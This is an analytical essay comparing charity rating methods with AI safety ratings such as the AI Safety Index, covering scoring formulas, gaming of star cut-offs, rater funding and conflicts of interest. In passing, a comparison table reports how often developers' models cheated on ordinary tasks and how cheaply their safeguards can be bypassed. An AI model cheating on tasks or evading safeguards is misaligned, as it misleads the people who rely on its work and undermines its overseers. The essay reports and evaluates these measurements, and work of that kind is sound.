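With a fixed formula, charities know in advance what will count, and two charities that report the same figures get the same score. A charity that thinks Charity Navigator has made a mistake can ask for a review. But when the formula is published, charities can see exactly where a small change will earn a star, and they respond to that. The score also can't reflect anything the formula's designers left out.

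CharityWatch's analysts use their judgment to adjust a charity's reported figures before they apply a formula. In one of its examples, two charities receive identical donations of medicine. One values the pills at $3 each and appears to spend 95% of its budget on programs, while the other values them at 10 cents and appears to spend 82%. A formula alone would use both figures as reported. The analysts generally leave donated goods out, and they count fundraising letters that include a little health advice as fundraising rather than education. They then apply a published scale. Donors who consider such letters educational can look up the ratios without that adjustment.

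The AI Safety Index's reviewers have much more freedom, and they may not use it evenly. In their comments on Current Harms, they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, citing its work for the Pentagon and a reported link to a strike on a school. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. The reviewers may have had good reasons for singling out Anthropic, and it still got the best grade in the domain. But a fixed rule would have required them to ask the same question about every company.

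A rater could get much of the benefit of both approaches by having its reviewers agree on weights before they see the evidence. A reviewer could later depart from the weights, but would have to publish a reason.

The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which hides how much they disagree. Suppose four reviewers all give one company a C, while two give another company an A and two give it an F. Both companies average 2.0, even though the reviewers agree that the first is mediocre and are split on whether the second is excellent or failing. A reader would surely want to know about that split.

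The Index shows some sign of such disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank about companies they may have to work with, but the Institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without saying who gave them.

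### Faults that no strength can offset

Any average lets an organisation make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. Charity Navigator's old formula made this harder but not impossible, since a charity with a perfect accountability score needed only a financial score of 85.9 to get four stars.

Some charity raters treat certain faults as decisive. CharityWatch gives an F to any charity with enough reserves to cover five years' spending or more, however efficient it is, although it also shows the grade the charity would otherwise have had. Charity Navigator gives no rating to a charity with a "Giving Not Recommended" alert.

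Charity Intelligence's *Rating Methodology* describes a more systematic version. The organization, which rates more than 800 Canadian charities from zero to five stars, first calculates a weighted score. A charity must then meet a set of requirements to get three, four or five stars. Fundraising costs make up only 12.5% of the score, so a charity that spends 45% of its donations on fundraising could in theory score 87.5%. But four stars require fundraising costs below 42%, so it can't get more than three. Administrative costs make up 2.5% of the score, yet a charity that spends 35% or more on them can't get four stars either.

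The AI Safety Index has no hurdles. If the Institute failed every company with an F in any domain, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would join the three that already fail, because all six have an F for existential safety. A company that doesn't intend to build AI more capable than people could object that it doesn't need a plan for controlling such AI. The Institute allowed for this in the previous edition, where it recommended that companies either present a plan or make clear that they were not pursuing such systems.

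A narrower hurdle would be easier to defend. For example, a rater could give no more than a D to any developer that releases a highly capable model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. A good whistleblowing policy would not make up for skipping that test, because it does nothing for the victims of an attack the test might have prevented.

The drawback of hurdles is that one mistaken measurement can decide the grade, whereas it would move an average only slightly. A rater should therefore use few hurdles, base them on things it can establish with confidence, and let the organisation respond before publishing the grade.

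### Publishing a range or a profile

A rater can show how robust a grade is by recalculating it several ways, for example by leaving out one domain at a time, and publishing the range. With the letters from the summer 2026 Index, leaving out each domain in turn gives 2.40 to 2.80 for Anthropic, 1.98 to 2.26 for OpenAI and 1.80 to 2.14 for Google DeepMind. Rounded down, Anthropic's range is C+ to B-, and the other two both get C- to C.

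These ranges can make the ranking look less certain than it is. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's ranges overlap, but OpenAI scores higher whichever domain is left out, because each omission affects both companies. A rater that publishes ranges should also state which differences in rank remain in every case.

A profile avoids the problem of weights by reporting each piece of evidence separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists several elements and which developers' policies contain each one. It finds some form of accountability in 12 policies but conditions for halting development in only eight. A reader who cares most about halting conditions can look them up without accepting anyone else's priorities.

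But recording only whether a policy contains an element is crude. METR's eight include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the same four companies that the AI Safety Index criticised for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. A profile would need at least to rate the strength of each condition, which brings back some of the judgment it was meant to avoid.

Profiles also leave readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and most readers of an AI rating probably want a quick verdict, as GiveWell's followers did. The Charity Navigator ratings of 2026 are a reasonable compromise, since they keep the stars, show how many of the four areas are complete, and mark anything with too little data as "unscored". The AI Safety Index already prints its six domain grades under the overall one, and adding the range of reviewers' grades would take up little space.

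### How far AI ratings agree

If raters using different methods reach similar conclusions, readers can be more confident that the result doesn't depend on one formula. The table compares four AI ratings of the same developers. SaferAI scores companies' risk management out of 100%. The figures here are from 2025, before its latest update. FAR.AI's figure is the estimated cost of finding a reusable way past a model's safeguards, and Gray Swan's is how often a model cheated on ordinary tasks.

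| Developer | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | FAR.AI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 35% | Over $14,000 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Over $14,000 | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Under $300 | 8.0% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 22% | Not tested | Not compared |
| xAI | 0.65 | 18% | $58 | 50.9% |

All four put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places and xAI last. The Index, FAR.AI and Gray Swan also place Google DeepMind between those two and xAI. A rater that ranked these four companies at random would produce this pattern one time in 12, so FAR.AI and Gray Swan are unlikely to both match the Index by luck.

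The agreement with SaferAI is less impressive because the two ratings are not independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI provided, although its own reviewers do the grading. Two raters who apply the same checklist to the same documents will tend to reach similar conclusions and may make the same mistakes.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan collect their own evidence by testing models, so their agreement with the Index counts for more. But all three could be measuring a developer's resources rather than its care about safety. A developer with plenty of money and staff can afford to write a detailed framework, answer a long survey and build strong filters.

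A company's rank also depends on which of its models is tested. For Google DeepMind, the table uses Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon, but the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash would put the company below xAI. The Index gives each company one grade, so a customer who relied on it could easily choose a much worse model than the grade suggests.

Some of the disagreements arise because the ratings measure different things. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind in 2025, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI looks mainly at commitments, and it found few firm ones in Google DeepMind's policies despite the company's good safety research. The AI Safety Index counts that research in a separate domain. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is harder to compare because its three highest scorers from 2025 do not appear in the AI Safety Index.

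## Finding out whether a rating changes behaviour

A rating achieves little unless someone acts on it, even if several raters agree. Donors might give more to charities with more stars, and charities might change how they work to earn more stars. Both effects are hard to show, because well-run charities are likely to get good ratings and also to be good at raising money. Four-star charities could therefore receive more than three-star ones even if donors ignored the ratings.

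Mayo's *Navigating the Notches*, drafted in 2021 and published in 2025, avoids this problem by using a day when many charities' ratings changed although the charities themselves had not. It covers Charity Navigator's ratings of about 9,000 charities a year from 2002 to 2019.

### Stars that changed overnight

On June 1, 2016, Charity Navigator switched to three-year averages and added a new measure of debt, which changed the star ratings of about 27% of charities. These charities could not have prepared for the change, because most of the spending that went into the new averages had already happened.

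Mayo compared charities that rose from three stars to four with charities that stayed at three. In the published version, the fourth star raised donations by 6%. Losing a star had no clear effect, and Mayo suggests that existing donors may not recheck a rating once they trust a charity. But the draft's estimate for charities that dropped from four stars to three is compatible with anything from a 5% fall in donations to a 5% rise, so losing a star may have reduced donations almost as much as gaining one raised them.

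Recovery from a bad year could also explain the 6%. Averaging helps a charity whose latest year was worse than the two before it, and such a charity might have recovered anyway. Mayo found that the charities whose ratings changed had not differed significantly beforehand from the rest in assets or donations, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Some of the extra money may have come from other charities. In the draft, donations to two-star charities fell from $17.0 billion to $13.3 billion around the time of the change, while donations to all the charities in the data rose. Mayo treats this as only suggestive. Part of the fall could also be due to charities moving out of the two-star group.

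### Charities just above the line

If charities ignored the stars, about as many should score just above a cut-off as just below it. Four stars begin at 90, and Mayo's data contains 6,697 ratings between 89 and 90 but 7,644 between 90 and 91. Economists call a surplus like this "bunching".

To measure it, Mayo sorted the scores into bins 0.2 points wide and counted the charities in each. She then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the cut-off, to estimate the distribution without a cut-off. The real counts were above the curve just past 90 and below it just before. Each charity that moves up leaves a gap below, so she widened the region below the cut-off until the shortage there matched the surplus above. Finally, she divided the surplus by the height of the curve. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 charities per point and there are 2,000 more than predicted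 just above the cut-off, the result is two points.

In the draft, Mayo interprets her result as showing that charities near the four-star cut-off score roughly two points higher than they would on a scale without stars. The published version describes the response as equivalent to halving administrative spending, which is the cut charities would have needed if they had changed nothing else. In practice they adjusted fundraising costs too, so the figure does not mean that they halved administrative spending. When Mayo looked for bunching in the administrative share, she found a clear effect only in 2018, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points.

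The pattern fits the idea that charities sought four stars to attract donations. Food banks, housing charities and those most dependent on donations bunched strongly at four stars, while arts and medical charities did not. Bunching became less distinct in 2016, when the formula changed, and sharpened again as charities learned the new one. A rater that changes its formula to stop organisations gaming it may therefore reduce the gaming for only a year or two.

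Charities made less effort with their accountability scores, and many settled for 89 out of 100. This is odd if charities do whatever is easiest, because adopting a missing whistleblower or conflict-of-interest policy would have earned them four points. Perhaps managers watched their finances more closely, or did not know how many points the policies were worth.

Homonoff, Spreen and St.Clair (2019), in *Balance Sheet Insolvency and Contribution Revenue in Public Charities*, found that charities also cluster at a threshold no rater set. An unusual number reported net assets just above zero, and they received more in contributions than charities reporting negative net assets. Donors seem to use zero as a rough test of financial health, and some managers inflate their figures to pass it.

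### Real savings and false ones

Mayo used two methods to find out whether charities near the cut-off had really reduced costs. For one, Mayo assumed that a charity has little reason to misstate its wage bill or total spending, but can easily relabel office costs as program costs.

Suppose a typical unrated food bank spends $1 million, including $800,000 on programs and $500,000 on wages (the two categories overlap). Its wages equal 62.5% of its program spending. If a rated food bank has the same total spending and wages but reports $900,000 of program spending, its ratio is 55.6%. It may have relabelled $100,000 of other spending as program spending.

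Mayo found that 19% of rated charities were more than one standard deviation below the figure expected from unrated charities in their field. In a normal distribution, 16% would be that low, so the excess is small. Rated charities may also actually spend more on programs, as Charity Navigator wanted. This method provides only weak evidence of misreporting.

The other method is simpler and more convincing. Mayo added up the lines in charities' tax returns and found that some charities had reported total expenses below the sum of the lines, or total revenue above it. The average understatement of expenses was only $22, so many of these errors may have been accidental. But accidental errors should remove a star as often as they add one, and the charities with these errors were clustered just above the four-star cut-off. When Mayo recalculated their scores with the correct totals, the cluster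 moved below the cut-off.

Such errors account for at least 2% of the bunching from 2017 to 2019. Misreporting probably accounts for more, because a charity that relabels its costs consistently will have totals that add up. How much of the rest comes from real savings is unknown.

### Cut-offs and continuous scores

A charity that scores 89 can gain a star with one more point, while a charity that scores 82 can't. If donors responded to the exact score instead, each charity would gain a little from an extra point. Mayo concludes that cut-offs produce large changes in a few organisations, while continuous scores spread smaller changes across many.

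Suppose that charities' scores are evenly distributed between 80 and 90, and that raising a score by x points costs a charity $5,000 × x². If reaching 90 brings in $60,000, a charity will pay for an improvement of up to about 3.5 points, so only those above about 86.5 will try to reach it. If every point brings in $6,000 instead, each charity will improve by 0.6 points, because further improvement would cost more than it earns.

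| | Cut-off at 90 | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of charities that improve | 35% | 100% |
| Average improvement among those | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Average improvement across all charities | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Average cost across all charities | $6,900 | $1,800 |

In this example, both systems produce the same total improvement, but it costs almost four times as much with a cut-off because a few charities have to make large changes. With a different cost curve, either system could produce more improvement. Mayo leaves open which is better, since donors may find stars easier to use. Cut-offs also make more sense when they mark a real difference in safety, such as whether a developer has tested for a particular danger.

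It is unclear whether donors respond to the star or the score. In her draft, Mayo concludes that the star matters more, because an extra star is associated with almost 8% more in donations and an extra point with 0.8%. But the two- and three-star bands are each ten points wide, and ten extra points would be associated with about the same increase as a star. The bunching does show that many managers act as though the star matters.

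### Why other studies disagree

*Charity Ratings* (Yörük, 2016) studied 5,400 charities from 2007 to 2010 and found that an extra star generally had a minor and often insignificant effect on donations, but raised donations to small charities by 19.5%. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Better Ratings Help Small Charities but Not Big Ones* (2016), "small" meant less than $8.5 million in assets and relatively low fundraising expenses, and the extra star was worth $353,000 on average. Yörük's explanation is that donors already know the Salvation Army but need help judging a charity they have never heard of.

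Yörük compared charities just above a cut-off with charities just below it. On the old 70-point scale, a charity with 60.1 points should be much like one with 59.9 except for its fourth star. Bunching just above the cut-off undermines this comparison. If a charity got to 60.1 because a capable finance director trimmed its costs in time, it may well be better at fundraising too. It would then have received more donations even without the fourth star, but Yörük's method would count them as an effect of the star.

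This would make Yörük's estimates too high. But Mayo says bunching was less pronounced in those years, so the bias may have been modest.

It is also unclear from the two studies which charities gain most. In her draft, Mayo found the largest gain, 11%, among small charities. In a later article for The Conversation, she instead reported that large charities, those with more than $5.6 million in net assets, gained 9% from a fourth star, compared with about 6% for charities overall. Mayo's and Yörük's results may differ partly because they define size differently, since a charity with $7 million could be large in one study and small in the other. That can't explain why Mayo's own results changed direction, so raters should not rely on either version.

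*Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State from 2004 to 2007 and found that changes in ratings tended not to affect donations. The ten charities interviewed for the study believed that donors relied on familiarity, word of mouth and a charity's visibility in its community.

The interviews are plausible, but 90 charities are too few to rule out an effect of 6%. Suppose half of them gained a star, and donations to a typical charity vary by about 30% from year to year. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the study would usually miss a real gain of 6%.

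In *The Impact of Charity Ratings on the Behavior of Donors and Nonprofits* (2013), Litman looked at how charities, rather than donors, responded to ratings. Litman divided 368 charities into fifths by rating for each year from 2004 to 2009. Of those in the lowest fifth, 57% were still there a year later. In the middle fifth, about a third rose, a third fell and a third stayed. Litman concluded that charities made little or no effort to improve their finances for the sake of a rating.

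But these figures rank charities against each other, so they would not have changed if every charity had improved by the same amount. A charity could also have gained a star by moving from 59.5 points to 60 without leaving its fifth. Litman's results are compatible with Mayo's, because most charities could ignore a rating while those near a cut-off respond to it. Charity Navigator also became better known after 2009, which would have given charities more reason to respond.

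A remaining difficulty is that one charity's rating may affect another's donations. *Collective reputations* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) found, across 3,120 charities, that donations to a charity rose and fell with the ratings of its peers. *The effect of peer ratings on nonprofit contributions* (Pela, 2024) found the opposite, as if similar charities competed for the same donors, but Pela doubted that comparing charities on either side of a cut-off was sound. If Pela's finding is right, part of Mayo's 6% is money that moved from the charities she used for comparison, so the fourth star raised total giving by less than it seems.

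### Who acts on an AI rating?

No comparable study exists for AI safety ratings, and it isn't obvious whose behaviour to measure. Customers are the nearest equivalent to donors. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both the highest grades in the AI Safety Index and some of the most capable models, so it would be hard to tell from their sales whether customers were responding to the grades or the models. Investors could plausibly treat a low grade as a warning of lawsuits, and engineers could plausibly use grades to choose an employer, but there is no good evidence that many do.

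Journalists use the Index. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December 2025 edition under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their existential safety grades. The headline left out Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had also received an F in that domain. Axios led its report on the summer 2026 edition with the weakened safety pledges rather than the ranking. Bad publicity may therefore depend on how famous a company is and what makes a good story, as well as on its grade.

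Regulators might use the Index too, but regulation also influences the Index. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers summaries of the European Union's code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois as reference points. If a developer changes a policy to comply with one of these laws, its grade may improve even if nobody at the company has read the Index.

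Campaigners have used the Index to press AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only rated company to have published its full policy. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cited the Index's findings in urging the others to do the same. By December, Anthropic had shared more details with the Future of Life Institute and promised to publish its policy soon, which it had done by July 2026.

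This is probably the best example of a developer making a useful change that the Index had called for. But the campaign and OpenAI's example also put pressure on the developer. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

The clearest direct response to the Index is less impressive, because Meta only answered a survey, which doesn't make a model safer. In December 2025 the Institute advised Meta to complete its survey, and Meta completed the next one. The survey exists only for the Index, so the Index must have influenced Meta's decision.

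### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The Index has appeared four times since December 2024. That month's edition covered six companies, according to *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024). Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The table shows the eight companies that appeared in both.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
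|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Meta would have come fourth even if its score had not changed, because scores fell at the companies just above and below it. Its score rose, but not necessarily because of the Index. Meta published a more detailed safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. Its largest gain, from a D- to a D+, was in information sharing, where answering the survey earns credit.

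Meta's grade also fell in one domain, Current Harms, from a D+ to a D-. Two of the indicators were new, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The lower grade may therefore reflect a broader definition of harm as well as anything Meta did in those seven months.

xAI stopped answering the survey, and its largest falls were in governance and information sharing. Sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, which makes up most of the governance domain, so silence may have cost xAI more than the one indicator for taking part. But DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, fell slightly further than xAI. Something other than a newly unanswered survey can evidently produce a fall of that size, perhaps the changes to the panel and the indicators.

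With so few companies, even a correct prediction would be weak evidence. Someone who predicted in December that Meta would improve most, because it was about to cooperate with the Institute, would have had a one in eight chance of being right by luck. There is also no good comparison group, because the developers that the Index leaves out are mostly smaller or less advanced, and face different laws and competitors.

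### The cost of breaking a promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause. If the Index strongly influenced developers, the companies that care most about their grades should have been reluctant to do this.

Competition is a likely reason for the change, since some of the new pledges depend on what rivals do. Heidy Khlaaf is harsher in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, saying that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Either way, a letter grade did not stop the change.

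The grades gave the companies little reason not to weaken their pledges. Although the reviewers criticised the weaker pledges, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition, and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The reviewers had reasons for the higher grades, such as Anthropic's plans for outside reviews and Meta's better account of possible threats. But an executive who looked only at the grades could conclude that weakening a pledge carried no penalty.

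Developers have also been slow to follow the Institute's harder advice. In December 2025 it urged several of them to set measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the following July it found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. It also advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws, but reviewers still found both companies hostile to regulation at times. The Index may still have had an effect, because the companies might have retreated further without it.

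### A study that could work with nine companies

Researchers could start by looking at when developers publish policy changes. For the summer 2026 edition, the Institute sent out its survey on April 20 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3. If developers prepare for the Index, they should publish more policy changes in those six weeks than in other six-week periods, and the changes should mostly concern things that the Index grades.

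The Midas Project's log of policy edits would provide many of the dates. Researchers could leave out changes that a law required around the same time. This would take little work, and they could repeat it for every edition. However, it would only detect changes made before a deadline, and a company embarrassed by a bad grade might take months to respond.

A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Nine companies are too few to randomise, but the Institute could randomise its recommendations instead.

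1. For each developer, list 12 specific faults that it could fix within six months, such as a framework that doesn't say who can stop a release.
2. Choose six at random to publish with the developer's grade. Seal the other six in a dated file that nobody at the company can see.
3. After six months, have assessors who don't know which faults were public check which ones the developer has fixed.
4. Ask for evidence that practice has changed, not just the wording of a policy.
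5. Publish the sealed list and the results.

This would compare each developer with itself, so a new chief executive or a new law should affect published and sealed faults alike. The Institute would have to tell companies immediately about any fault that could cause serious harm, and leave that fault out of the experiment. It could also use only faults that its earlier editions had not mentioned, since it already publishes the evidence behind its grades.

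A developer might fix published faults by moving staff from other safety work, including work on the sealed faults. The experiment would then exaggerate the benefit of publishing. Researchers could check whether developers fixed fewer of the sealed faults than they had of similar faults in the previous six months. If criticism of one fault instead led a developer to review everything, the experiment would miss some of the benefit.

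With nine developers, there would be 54 published faults and 54 sealed ones. If developers fixed 15% of the sealed faults and publication raised that rate to 40%, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. If publication raised the rate only to 25%, the chance would be about one in four. Repeating the experiment with new faults in the next edition would raise that chance to about 45%.

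## Paying for ratings and keeping the rater independent

Readers rarely pay for ratings. Donors can look up a charity on Charity Navigator for free, and policymakers can read the AI Safety Index for free. The money has to come from someone else, who may want something in return.

### Where charity raters get their money

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance evaluates charities for free, but a charity that meets all 20 standards can pay a yearly fee to display the Alliance's seal. This gives the Alliance a financial reason to pass charities. Suppose it evaluates 1,500 charities, 40% of them pass, and half of those pay an average of $5,000 a year for the seal. The Alliance would earn $1.5 million a year from seals. If it became slightly more lenient and passed 50%, it would earn another $375,000 a year.

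The Better Business Bureau, which licenses its name to the Alliance, shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. In 2010, ABC News reported that two small-business owners in Los Angeles had their grades rise from a C or C- to an A+ after they paid for membership. Someone else had registered a fake business called Hamas, paid the fee and received an A-. The Bureau's formula gave members extra points. The Bureau dropped those points, and in 2013 it expelled the Los Angeles branch. These grades were for businesses, but a rater that charges charities has much the same temptation to favor those that pay.

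Candid gives its seals away and earns money from grants and from selling access to its data. It therefore needs charities to keep filling in their profiles, which makes publishing bad news about them awkward. In 2017, GuideStar labelled 46 nonprofits that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, considered hate groups. It removed the labels within weeks, after complaints and threats against its staff. Protecting the staff was reasonable, but donors could not tell from the removal whether the labels were accurate.

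Charity Navigator and CharityWatch rely mainly on donations. A rater funded this way has to please the public rather than charities, and the public likes simple numbers. This is partly why Charity Navigator has kept its financial measures.

GiveWell's donors pay for its research, and it takes no fee from the charities it recommends. It also tries not to depend on any one funder for more than about a fifth of its operating budget. But GiveWell attracts donors by showing how much good their money does, and its own researchers produce the estimates, so an optimistic estimate of lives saved makes both the charity and GiveWell look better. GiveWell publishes its calculations, so outsiders can at least check them.

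### GiveWell's 2007 deception

GiveWell was less than a year old when its founders deceived people about who was recommending it. In December 2007, Holden Karnofsky used a pseudonym on the website MetaFilter to ask how to find good charities, then used another account to recommend GiveWell. Other users worked out what he had done. He and Elie Hassenfeld had also praised GiveWell in comments on many blogs without saying they worked there.

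This was especially damaging for an organisation that criticised charities for being secretive. GiveWell's board removed Karnofsky as executive director and fined him $5,000. GiveWell apologised publicly, told its existing donors what had happened, and released a recording of the meeting where the board decided the penalties. The episode still appears on its public list of mistakes.

The deception concerned GiveWell's marketing, and nobody showed that it had changed a charity's rating. But donors in 2007 couldn't easily tell whether it had, and GiveWell's response helped them judge the organization. A rater that quietly deleted the posts would have been harder to trust afterwards, even if its research was just as good.

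### Appeals and corrections

Raters also make honest mistakes, and the rated organisation is often the first to notice. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index therefore show drafts to the organisations they rate before publishing, and Charity Navigator reviews ratings that charities dispute.

An organisation only appeals when its score is too low, so even an honest appeals process pushes scores up, as happened with Stanford's index. If a rater makes equal numbers of errors in each direction and corrects only those that organisations complain about, the remaining errors will all favour the organisations. Organisations with more staff will probably also appeal more often.

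A rater can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of scores that nobody has disputed. It should publish each correction with the evidence for it, so that readers can tell whether new evidence or private persuasion changed the score. Outsiders also need a way to challenge high scores. In 2022, GiveWell offered prizes of up to $20,000 for criticism of its cost-effectiveness research, which gave people with no stake in a charity a reason to look for errors.

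### How much warning to give

A rater that changes its method has to decide how much notice to give. Suppose it plans to require developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. A careful developer without such tests would need six months to build them, but a cynical one could write a page in a week claiming to have them.

| Notice given | Rater accepts a written description | Rater inspects the test records |
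|---|---|---|
| None | Both fail | Both fail |
| One month | Only the cynical developer passes | Both fail |
| One year | Both pass | Only the careful developer passes |

If the rater accepts a written description without checking it, no amount of notice will help it identify the careful developer. Short notice is the worst choice, because it gives a cynical developer enough time to write the description but a careful one too little time to do the work. Long notice works well only when the rater can check what developers have done.

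Raters should therefore announce a requirement early if meeting it is useful in itself, as with a new safeguard or a whistleblowing policy. They should announce the subjects of a new test but not its questions. Changes to weights and cut-offs are harder to handle, since the bunching Mayo found shows that charities learn a formula and aim for its thresholds. A rater could apply new weights to evidence it has already collected, as Charity Navigator largely did with its three-year averages in 2016, and publish the old and new scores side by side so that an organisation can see if its grade fell because the formula changed.

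### A rater that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute does not depend on AI developers for money. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, its largest known gift. Critics more often object that the Institute campaigns on AI policy while grading the companies it wants regulated.

One of the Index's indicators illustrates this objection. It records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company with excellent safety practices that considers a ban unworkable would lose credit for disagreeing with its rater. The indicator is weak even for readers who support the ban, because a company could sign the statement and carry on as before.

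Under equal weights, endorsement would add at most 0.07 points, the same as answering the survey, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. The same domain also covers how companies engage with safety regulation and whether their leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks. Both are reasonable to examine, but the Institute has strong opinions on them.

The Future of Life Institute says its seven outside reviewers assign the grades and can give any indicator as little weight as they like. It chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

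This answers only part of the objection, because the Institute still selects the reviewers, the indicators and the companies, and collects the evidence. Some reviewers are campaigners themselves. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement. It would be hard to find seven experts on AI risk with no views on what to do about it, so a panel with more varied views is more realistic than a neutral one.

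Readers can test how much the Institute's priorities affect the ranking. Leaving out the whole information-sharing domain and averaging the other five published letter grades gives the official order, except that Alibaba Cloud moves just ahead of Z.ai. Leaving out existential safety as well gives the same order. The campaign may influence how harsh the grades are, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic is at the top or Mistral at the bottom.

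A different kind of conflict involves Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's founders, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Index. Elon Musk gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI has an F. None of this shows that money influenced a grade, and other raters using their own tests also place Anthropic near the top. Still, the Institute's assurance about conflicts covers its reviewers, and a similar statement about its founders and donors beside the results would help readers.

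The Institute has become stricter about others' conflicts of interest. In two questions in its 2026 survey, it asks developers to describe their relationship with each outside tester, including financial ties, shared governance and whether the tester depends on the developer for business. The Institute can then record all outside testing in the Index and judge separately how independent it was. However, the developers supply this information themselves, and some did not respond.

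### Raters with customers in the industry

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index alongside a taxonomy of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It names 24 other supporting partners, including the model developers AI21, NAVER and Nous Research and the security company CrowdStrike. It also discloses that industry partners identified the harms in the first version as the most concerning.

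Companies that use and build models know a lot about what goes wrong with them, so consulting them makes sense, but they may steer the rater towards harms they already handle well. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy as matters of judgment or context, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether any partner argued for leaving them out. Publishing the partners' comments on the draft taxonomy and stating beside the scores which partners have models in the ranking and which buy services from Artificial Analysis would both help.

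Gray Swan is also one of those partners, so the two raters are not entirely separate. It sells security testing and protection for AI systems, and developers have sponsored some of its public contests. A company that sells protection gains when its ratings show that models are unsafe, but it might also hesitate to embarrass a large client. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, since a rater could be harsh on everyone except its clients.

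Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The result may well be correct, and Gray Swan tests every new release, which leaves it less room to favour anyone. But its questions are private, so outsiders can't easily rule out an unconscious preference for OpenAI. An independent laboratory could check the result by running a random sample of the scenarios on Astra and its closest rivals.

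### The auditors that six companies will hire

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

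The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
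| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Each company chooses its own auditor. The commitment, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies will presumably pay, since they do the hiring and the Accord provides no other funding. The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the published commitments requires a company to release the report, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline.

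A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Even a thorough audit might not help a rater much, because the rater could confirm that the company had an auditor but not what the auditor found. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) did not sign the Accord.

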